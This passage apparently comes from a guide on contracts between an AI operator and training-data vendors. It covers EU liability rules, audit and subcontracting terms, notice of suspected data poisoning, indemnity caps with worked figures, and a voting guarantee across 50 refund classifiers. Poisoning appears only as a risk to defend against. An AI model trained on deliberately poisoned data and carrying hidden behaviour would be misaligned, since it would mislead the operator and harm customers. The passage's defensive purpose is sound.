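The assurance case could become evidence in court, so some operators may be tempted to leave out their doubts. But the managers who approve releases need to know about those doubts.

### Contract terms with vendors

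A contract can't limit what the operator owes an injured customer, but it can let the operator recover some of the money from a supplier. The directive already allows this between companies liable for the same damage. But if training data don't count as a component, the vendor isn't liable under the directive, and the operator may have to rely on the contract. An operator may also agree to give up its right to recover money from a small software supplier.

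For high-risk systems, the European Union requires a written agreement between the operator and suppliers of models, tools, services, components or processes. The 2026 changes added fines for breaking this rule. The agreement must set out the information and technical access the operator needs to comply. The list doesn't include data, although a labelling firm could count as supplying a service. An operator that buys a finished dataset should ask for the same terms, because the law may not require them.

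Vendors have understandable reasons to resist some of the terms that an operator needs.

| Term | What the operator wants | Likely objection | Possible compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit rights | To inspect the vendor's checks and worker records | Inspectors could see other clients' secrets | An independent auditor who sees only this project |
| Subcontracting | To approve subcontractors and trace every item to one worker | Names would expose workers' private details and the vendor's recruiting network | A permanent code for each worker, with names available after an incident |
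| Incident notice | To hear of any suspected poisoning within two days | Most suspicions are false and could harm honest workers | Notice when the vendor removes a worker for cheating, with a list of their items |
| Indemnity | To have the vendor cover all losses from bad data | Losses could far exceed the vendor's fee | A cap that rises if the vendor skipped agreed checks |

The subcontracting term also affects the technical guarantee. If a writer works for two subcontractors under different codes, the writer's items could reach two of the 50 refund classifiers. The operator would then need a lead of five votes, instead of three, to be safe.

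An indemnity may cover less than it seems to if the vendor's liability is capped at its fee. If the vendor charges $10 for each of its 600,000 items, the fee is $6 million, and the operator would have to pay the other $14 million of a $20 million loss. The operator could ask the vendor to carry insurance for more than the fee, but the vendor would probably add the cost to its price.

The operator may also be unable to prove that a particular batch caused the harm, because methods for tracing an answer to training data are unreliable. The contract could instead require the vendor to pay when the operator finds deliberately poisoned items in a delivery and has to retrain. Both companies should sign a list of the items' hashes on delivery, so that neither can dispute what the vendor supplied.
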